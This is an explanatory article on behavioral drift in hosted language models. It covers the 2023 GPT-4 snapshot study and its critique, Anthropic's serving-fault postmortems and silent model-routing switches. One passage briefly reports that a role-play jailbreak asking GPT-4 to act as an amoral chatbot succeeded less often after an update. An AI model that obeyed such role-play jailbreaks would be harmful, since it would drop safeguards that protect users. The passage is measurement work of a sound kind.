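# Why updates to language models can remove behaviors that deployers and communities relied on

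## What an update to a language model changes

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many products from other companies, including customer-service lines, coding tools and language courses. These companies, called deployers, build on a model that belongs to someone else, the provider, and pass its answers on to their own users. The provider keeps replacing the model. Anthropic, Claude's maker, retired eight models between January and November 2026, according to the dates in its *Model deprecations*.

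A new version usually scores higher on average than the one it replaces, but it can do worse at something that particular people depended on. Engineers call this a regression. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most of its measurements had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It said this was why it let customers stay on an older version. A developer later quoted the statement in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on the company's forum.

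### From training to the user

Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. The resulting base model can continue a document in any language that the text covered well, but it makes a poor assistant and may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, the developer trains the model on example responses and then on reward, a score that people or another program give to the model's own attempts. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, yet it determines much of the model's manner, including the tone, length, caution, formatting and language of its replies.

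Several layers stand between the finished weights and a user. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the provider or deployer places before the conversation. Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Serving software spreads requests over many machines and picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. It may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization). A change in any of these layers can alter the answers even if the weights stay the same. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, three times. The company blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

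The last layer is the name a program uses to request a hosted model. The name can refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model and often has a date in its name, or to an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. Pinning means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias, so that the version changes only when the customer chooses or the provider withdraws the snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended snapshots for products in live use. Google offers a "latest" alias that it switches with every release, after two weeks' notice by email.

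Customers cannot always tell whether a model name refers to a snapshot or is an alias. `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-opus-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes this as a common confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots keep performance and behavior consistent, but lists only one name for the model, which has no date. Google says its stable models "usually don't change".

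### Four events that look alike

When users complain that "the model changed", any of four things may have happened.

The provider may be serving the same weights differently. Pinning a snapshot gives little protection against this. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each snapshot but notes that the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. If a fault in one of these components is the cause, the provider can in principle undo the damage completely, since the weights are intact.

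In some updates, the provider trains the same base model further and releases the result as a new snapshot. Most of the old abilities carry over, but the additional training can overwrite some, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A customer who has pinned the earlier snapshot is not affected until the provider retires that snapshot.

A third kind of update is a new model trained from scratch on a different selection of text. If it lacks a behavior its predecessor had, "forgetting" is a misleading word, because the new weights never encoded that behavior. Any similarities between the two models come from overlap in their training data and methods. Even a clearly better new model will get some questions wrong that its predecessor got right, which researchers call negative flips. Customers cannot tell from a version number whether a release continues an old model or is a new one.

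When a provider retires a model, it stops serving it. The model itself does not change, but everyone who relied on it has to move to another, so pinning a version can postpone a change but not prevent it. The advance notice of retirement is called deprecation. Anthropic told developers on November 23, 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, giving them sixty days, the minimum notice it promises. From that date, requests for the model will return an error. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page uses "shut down" and "sunset" to mean retirement.

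*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that new weights, a revised safety policy, different serving software and ordinary randomness can all produce the same symptom, so the causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The symptom is called behavioral drift, a change over time in how a hosted model responds to the same requests, whatever the cause. In the paper's trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers took this as a hint of an unannounced change in infrastructure. Chance explains the result about as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, through the public web interface, and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

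Chauvin and colleagues used a more sensitive method. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) and recorded the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. When asked about earlier suspected changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

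The method can detect as little as one step of additional training, so a change it flags may be too small for any user to notice, let alone a loss. It also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware. Still, the count shows that many customers were getting something different from what they got the week before and had no way to learn why.

### Capability and disposition

An update can change a model's capability, meaning what it can do under some suitable prompt, or its disposition, meaning what it tends to do by default. Suppose a chatbot used to answer Icelandic messages in Icelandic, but after an update it answers them in English. If it still writes fluent Icelandic when the user asks for it, the update has changed its disposition but not its capability. If its Icelandic has wrong case endings however carefully the user asks, the capability has probably suffered too, though a better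 prompt might still produce correct Icelandic.

If a model replies in English instead of Icelandic after an update, it may have lost the disposition to use Icelandic or its knowledge of Icelandic grammar. These losses can feel much the same to the user, but the difference matters to the deployer because a line in the system prompt may repair the disposition but can't restore the lost knowledge.

Post-training can considerably change which language a model replies in by default. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) measured how often the base model of Cohere's Command R replied entirely in the language of the prompt. The average over fifteen languages was 86.2%. It rose to 99.0% with five worked examples in the prompt, so the model was able to stay in the prompt's language. After fine-tuning on English examples alone, the average without worked examples fell to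 77.8%.

That leaves open whether the tuned model kept the ability. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, offer evidence from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They examined the points in its output where it was liable to slip into the wrong language. The most probable token at those points was in the wrong language 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99% of cases. One would expect this pattern if the model's disposition had changed but its ability remained. Commercial models still made occasional slips of this kind in 2025. In a translation test, stray Latin script appeared in 0.67% of answers from GPT-5-Chat and 0.35% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.

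### Why averages hide small groups

Providers judge a release largely by averages, and an average gives each group a weight equal to its share of the test. Take a language that makes up 0.1% of requests, and let the success rate in it fall from 90% to 60%. The overall rate then moves by

0.001 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.0003,

or 0.03 percentage points. If everyone else's success rate rises by one point in the same release, the provider sees an overall gain of 0.97 points and has every reason to be pleased.

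The change would be hard to detect in the overall success rate, even if someone looked for it. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, about ten would be in the affected language, and the update would cause about three more wrong answers, a drop of 0.03 points. Chance alone shifts an overall success rate of 85% by around 0.36 points from one such sample to the next, twelve times as much. A small separate test of 200 questions in the language would clearly show the thirty-point fall, but someone has to think to run it. Though small as a proportion of all requests, the loss would mean 30,000 more failures a day for a service that handles 100 million daily requests.

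The Command R experiment shows the same pattern in measured results. Its average fell by 8.4 points after the English fine-tuning, but Arabic fell by 41 points, from 94.9% to 54.1%, while Italian rose by 22. The average counted all fifteen languages equally. Weighting them by use would have hidden the Arabic decline even more, judging by a sample in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026). Of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats with language models, 76.3% were in English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each, although Arabic speakers alone make up an estimated 5.2% of internet users. The sample covers only people who tried chatbots on a research website, not all of a provider's customers, and current traffic may well be more varied. But public rankings of models use this kind of data.

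Speakers of low-resource languages are the most exposed to these losses. A low-resource language has little digital text and few tools or tests compared with English, but there is no agreed cutoff. A common scale from 2020 sorts languages by their resources into classes from 0 to 5. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) counts classes 0 to 2 as low-resource. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also includes class 3, and notes that other researchers apply the label to Basque, which is in class 4.

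How well a model performs in a language depends heavily on how much text is available in that language. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave the same school mathematics problems to open-weight models in fifteen languages, including Icelandic. They estimated the amount of text in each language from its number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that this affected scores more than any other property of the language. The gap between languages with a lot of text and those with little was also wider in small models than in large ones. If that holds across updates, replacing a large model with a smaller, cheaper one reduces performance more in Icelandic than in English, though the study compared existing models and did not follow any through a replacement.

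Tests that might catch such losses are scarce. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that the ten best-supplied languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had one to three. In the lowest class, more than half of all testing was translation or sorting texts by sentiment or topic, and about 1% was following instructions. A translation test would miss the Icelandic user's problem because a translation request states which language to write in. Much of the test material is also translated from English, and *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores on translated tests agree less with local people's judgments than scores on locally adapted ones (0.47 against 0.68).

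Icelandic is better placed than most languages of its size, but it had only two public leaderboards for language models in October 2025, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). The one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind used six tests, four of which ask a model to choose between fixed options. An updated model could keep its scores on those four tests even if it had started replying to Icelanders in English.

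A deployer whose software accepts only one exact output format is in the same position as a small language community, and so is anyone who uses a model in a way few others do. Release notes seldom help them. Chishti and colleagues observe, without giving a count, that providers describe general improvements and rarely disclose regressions. A provider that measured only average performance would not see these groups' regressions and so could not disclose them.

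### What counts as silent

When people say that a provider changed a model silently, they may mean that it gave no notice, that the version name stayed the same, or that the announcement left out what got worse. Each complaint calls for different evidence. A change to how a pinned snapshot is served can be silent in all three senses. Google gives two weeks' warning before it changes its "latest" alias, but a customer may still have to discover on their own that some task now fails. Retirement notices that give a date and a recommended replacement very often omit what the replacement does worse.

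Assessing a report that a model "got worse" therefore means establishing what people lost and whether it was a capability or a disposition. It also means checking whether the evidence is a repeated measurement against a fixed snapshot, the provider's own admission, or users' impressions. The next step is to identify which of the four events caused the loss, although people outside the company may not be able to tell. What would have prevented the loss depends on the cause. A longer notice period would not prevent a fault in serving, for example, and a better test would not help someone whose model is about to be switched off.

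## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

By the early summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 believed that OpenAI had made it worse, which the company denied. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to March and June versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT. They reported large changes, including an apparent sharp drop in GPT-4's ability to recognize prime numbers. Much of that drop came from the choice of test questions, but other changes were real and would have broken working software.

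### Two snapshots of each model

The March snapshots were `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301`, and the June snapshots were `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on June 13, gave developers two weeks' notice before the aliases `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` switched to the new snapshots. The old snapshots remained available temporarily, so the researchers could query both versions.

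The first version of the study had four tests. The October 2023 version has eight, which the researchers count as seven tasks because two are on mathematics. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to a low 0.1. Each test had one main measure, and the researchers also recorded the length of the answers and how often the March and June versions of each model gave different answers.

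| Test | Questions | Main measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
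| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 7,405 | Matched the reference answer | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| Programming exercises | 50 | Ran as delivered and passed | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Matched the reference answer | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June, which OpenAI presumably wanted, since they included requests for illegal ways to make money. The June version also resisted a popular jailbreak better. When a prompt asked the model to play an amoral chatbot, direct answers fell from 78% to 31%. But its replies to sensitive questions shrank from about 650 characters to 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals.

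A small change in a score could hide larger changes in the answers. GPT-4 lost 4.5 points on the medical exam, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version may have corrected some old errors while making new ones. These two figures imply that negative flips, where a right answer became wrong, made up between 4.5% and 8.4% of the questions.

### A test made only of primes

In the first version of the study, the prime-number test asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime. Each question, such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", came with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Confino's *Over just a few months…* (2023), in Fortune, rounded these figures to 98% and 2%.

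By August 9, when AIwire (2023) covered the study, the figures for March and June were 84.0% and 51.1%. They had changed because the researchers added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. According to their breakdown, GPT-4 was right about 488 of the 500 primes and 352 of the 500 composites in March, or 840 of 1,000. In June it was right about 12 primes and 499 composites, or 511 of 1,000.

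A test made only of primes cannot distinguish a model that has lost some arithmetic ability from one that has changed its default answer. Suppose two programs do no arithmetic, and one always answers "prime" while the other always answers "composite". On 500 primes they score 100% and 0%, so replacing the first with the second looks like a severe loss of ability. On a balanced set of primes and composites both score 50%, which shows that neither program could tell them apart.

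| | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the program that always answers "composite". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had raised this objection to the first version of the study. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. They considered all four snapshots "equally awful" at the task.

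That verdict seems to conflict with the 70.4% of composites that GPT-4 recognized in March, probably because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded every product with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, 67% of which are even or end in 5. A person who called those numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime and about 67% of these composites right, for an overall score of 84%, the same as GPT-4's in March. The same person would get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but it makes the 84% weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

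Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the March version would list the divisors it needed to check and then declare the number prime without checking any. But Chen and colleagues later published answers in which it did write out the divisions, with occasional mistakes. For 4323, it correctly calculated that dividing by 3 gives 1441, but then said there was a remainder, so it missed that the number is composite.

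Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection was to how the programming exercises were scored. In June, GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code. These marks make the code display neatly in a chat window, but the code won't run if a program passes along the whole reply. The study counted these replies as failures without checking the code inside, so a model that had become better at programming could have scored worse.

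Both objections rested on a more general argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected updates to change behavior a good deal and capability very little, because updates usually involve fine-tuning and not new pretraining. They thought everything in the study fit that expectation.

### Skipped steps and ignored instructions

In the later version, Chen and colleagues cite the critique and add evidence on both points. After they removed the extra text around the code, GPT-4's success rate was 52% for March and 70% for June. With only 50 exercises, some of that nine-exercise gain could be luck. GPT-3.5 barely changed, going from 46% to 48%.

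They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its working before it answers. In March this raised GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number test from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it made almost no difference (51.0% without the request and 51.1% with it), because the model answered without writing out its working. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but thought it mattered little, because they believed the working in March had mostly not contributed to the answers.

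The happy-number test is harder to dismiss because the model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, so a switch from "yes" to "no" could not explain a change in its score. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. When the prompt did not ask GPT-4 to show its working, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With that request, it scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June. Nearly all of that drop came from GPT-4 again skipping the working, and it usually guessed 0 or 1 instead.

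The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, so they wrote tests that needed little knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4 obeyed an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. When told to describe a subject using only words that began or ended with a given letter, it complied 55% of the time in March and 10% in June. The June version also had more trouble with some pairs of instructions. When asked to capitalize every letter and put a comma after every word, it tended to put a comma after every letter.

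The largest drop in these tests should be read with caution. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets, but it wrote "[Yes]" where the March version had written "[yes]", and the researchers counted the capital letter as a failure. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program looking for the exact lowercase text would fail almost every time.

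Formatting also explains part of GPT-4's biggest gain, from 1.2% to 37.8% on the Wikipedia questions. For these questions the researchers used LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, which requires replies in a set format. In March GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so LangChain returned an error. The rise in its score therefore overstates how much better it became at finding the answers.

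### Changed habits, unproven losses

The study shows convincingly that GPT-4's behavior changed. A program that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have solved 26 of the 50 exercises in March and 5 in June, even though the code had improved. A survey tool that received answers to almost every question in March would have received mostly refusals in June. Vishal Misra, a Columbia computer scientist who had built data interfaces on GPT, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that "the behavior changes without you knowing". Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the behavior had changed, and wrote that it is little comfort to frustrated users that the old abilities still exist but now need different prompts.

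The evidence for lost capability is much weaker. To establish a loss, the researchers would have had to look for prompts that suited the June version, perhaps ones that got it to write out its working again, and then show that its best results were still worse than March's. They used the same prompts for both versions. This was the right way to test how the update would affect existing software, but it could not show what the new version was able to do. The drop on the medical exam is the most likely sign of lost knowledge, but it was also measured with only one prompt.

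The critique also does not prove that GPT-4 kept all its abilities. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability and said that slightly different prompts were enough to bring the abilities out. But fine-tuning is only usually expected to leave capabilities intact, and catastrophic forgetting is an exception. People outside OpenAI knew only a few details of how the company had trained the June snapshots, such as that it had fine-tuned them to call outside functions in a structured format. Chen and colleagues suggested that training to improve some tasks had side effects on others, but they did not claim that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose.

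Developers could avoid all of these changes by pinning the March snapshots, but OpenAI had planned to retire those on September 13, 2023. On July 20, the day after Fortune's article, it postponed their retirement until at least June 13, 2024, citing feedback from customers and its developer community. It also promised that for pinned models "we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

### Repeated measurements in 2025 and 2026

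The 2023 study could not test that promise because it compared snapshots with different names. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing brand recommendations, cites the study as evidence that models change without a new version name. That was true for developers who used the alias `gpt-4`, but the study offers no evidence that either snapshot changed after its release.

Researchers have since looked for drift by sending the same requests to the same model name over weeks or months. Under fixed snapshot names they have found only small changes, some of which are hard to distinguish from chance. They have found larger changes under aliases and in complete chatbots.

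Researchers comparing versions of a model need to know how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to check that the measured difference is about zero. Chen and colleagues did something close to this with the opinion survey. Two runs of the March GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June snapshots disagreed with each other on about 27%, far more than chance would produce. Kaplan reviewed several other studies of deployed models and found that none reported the smallest change it could detect.

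In one of these studies, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. According to Kaplan, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Chatbots with web search changed more slowly when *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked their ratings of presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Scores a day apart already differed somewhat, and for most chatbots the average difference was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger between scores 25 days apart. Mistral's average difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because its system changed once mid-month. The chatbots could read the news, so even the slow drift may not have come from changes to the models.

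Daily scores can mislead when each test runs only once a day. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested models from seven companies on about a hundred everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and reading transit maps. Between August 17 and 31, 2026, they tested most models daily and the more expensive ones less often. Scores fluctuated enough to change the ranking, but no model steadily improved or declined. If a model gets 70% of a hundred tasks right, chance can move its daily score by four or five points. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the text-based tests, so chance affected their averages more. In an earlier trial, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but a slight dip on one day is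 weak evidence that the change caused it.

The longest series of tests under a fixed snapshot name comes from Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. From August 5 to October 31, 2025, they gave the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` the same physics problem ten times every three hours and scored 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months. However, scores rose and fell in periodic patterns, which the researchers interpret as a daily cycle whose shape varies over the week. These patterns accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and together moved the score by up to 0.139 between peak and trough. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may serve the model more cheaply when demand is high, but they could not check this.

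Their evidence for the rhythms is weaker than their evidence against a trend. Chance alone would give each ten-answer average a typical error of about 0.08, five times the size of any single rhythm they identified. They also found no peak at exactly 24 hours and inferred the daily cycle from peaks at about 21 and 31 hours. A small check in *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was faster at the weekend but that its results were fairly stable over five days, which is too short a period to rule out a weekly rhythm.

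*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) offers more direct evidence of drift in a pinned model. Huang measured how strongly Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the first option on the page. The measure differed by 0.057 between answers given through a command-line program, which adds its own instructions, and answers to direct requests. When Huang repeated the measurement through a single channel between June and August 2026, it had shifted by 0.091 in the same direction under the same snapshot name. Drift over time therefore accounted for the whole difference, and any remaining effect of the added instructions was small enough to be chance.

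This was one measure on one model, and it does not mean that Claude's moral views had changed. In Huang's other checks, Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when retested after two to four weeks. A GPT model retested within days repeated its answers only 85.6% of the time, which Huang attributes to its greater randomness. Without a baseline for each model, a researcher could easily mistake that randomness for the effect of an update.

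## Changes behind an unchanged model name

In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that serves Claude made its answers worse for weeks, even for customers who had pinned a snapshot. Anthropic described the faults in unusual detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

### How identical weights give different answers

When someone writes to a chatbot, a router first picks a server for the request. The servers for one model can differ in hardware and settings, and a routing error can send the request to a server set up for another purpose or to another model. The product then adds its system prompt and may set the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Less effort is faster and cheaper but tends to give worse answers.

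The server then computes a score for every possible next token, rounding numbers along the way, so the order of additions can affect the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change this order. As Chauvin and colleagues explain, other customers' requests can therefore slightly alter the scores for an identical prompt.

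Lower precision makes rounding coarser. A common 16-bit format stores probabilities of 40.00% and 40.05% as the same number, which creates a tie, while a 32-bit format keeps the second one higher. Quantization rounds the weights themselves. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

Finally, the server turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

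*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

If a reply can begin with either an Icelandic word or an English one, and the Icelandic word's score is higher by 2, the reply begins in English 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 27% at 2. The server may also discard unlikely tokens before it picks one. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic.

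### Three faults in Claude in 2025

The first fault was in routing. On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an unreleased feature, a context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) Answers from these servers were worse, though Anthropic did not explain why. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Chishti and colleagues' figure of "up to 16% of requests" is accurate but describes only that hour.

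The harm was unevenly spread. Once someone's message had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

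The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English reply could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic undid the change and began checking for unexpected characters before each deployment. Such a check is simple for English text, but it would not detect a stray Danish word in an Icelandic reply if the word used only letters that Icelandic also uses.

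The third fault affected the choice of the next token. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate version of top-k, and for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong tokens, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

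| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4; later on Bedrock and Vertex AI | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Wrong choice of token | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

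Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Their complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company investigated only when the complaints grew more frequent late in the month. Its evaluations were too noisy to show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. It later promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the live system, which might have caught the routing error. It also switched to exact top-k despite a small loss of efficiency.

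The size of the problem became public in stages. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quoted an early notice that described a problem affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with an increase from August 29. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12 and linked the log to the full account on September 17. In that account, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical explanation makes an accident plausible, but outsiders cannot check the general denial.

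### Claude Code and ChatGPT in 2026

Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. This time the causes were in Claude Code and two related products, and customers who sent requests directly to the models were unaffected.

One cause was a deliberate change to a default setting. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and the company explained the decision in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The models' capabilities had not changed, and any user could restore the old behavior by changing the setting. Anthropic made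 the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 it restored the old default.

On March 26 Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude no longer had a record of why it had taken its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

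The last change was an instruction in the system prompt to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the April 16 release, Anthropic investigated the complaints by removing lines of the prompt and running a wider set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Running the wider set before the release would probably have revealed the drop.

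In August 2026, some ChatGPT users received answers from a smaller model than the one they had selected. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported server records from August 23 showing that GPT-5.5-mini had answered a request to GPT-5.6 Thinking, and said ChatGPT had shown no notice of the switch. According to a user in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had moved about 3% of turns by Pro and Thinking users to the smaller model.

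In its closing reply in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account. It would not give details of these checks. The posts don't show how many people the fault affected or how many OpenAI had restricted on purpose.

A translator had reported a similar switch that spring in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*. The translator noticed a sudden change of tone, then found in a data export that GPT-5.4 had written every reply even though GPT-5.5 was selected. OpenAI had not confirmed a cause.

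### Detecting a change from outside

Users who have no such records can still compare answers. A tester collects many replies to fixed prompts and checks whether two collections could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by comparing how similar replies are within each collection and between the two. For one-word replies, the distance between collections A and B is

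*D* = P(two replies from A match) + P(two replies from B match) − 2 × P(a reply from A matches one from B).

Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the hosted version answers "yes" 90% of the time. The distance between them is then *D* = 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, whereas two identical models give 0. Comparing only the most common answer would miss the change, because it is "yes" for both. For longer replies, the researchers counted how many positions matched. To check whether chance could explain a distance, a tester can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two collections and count how often the shuffled collections are at least as far apart.

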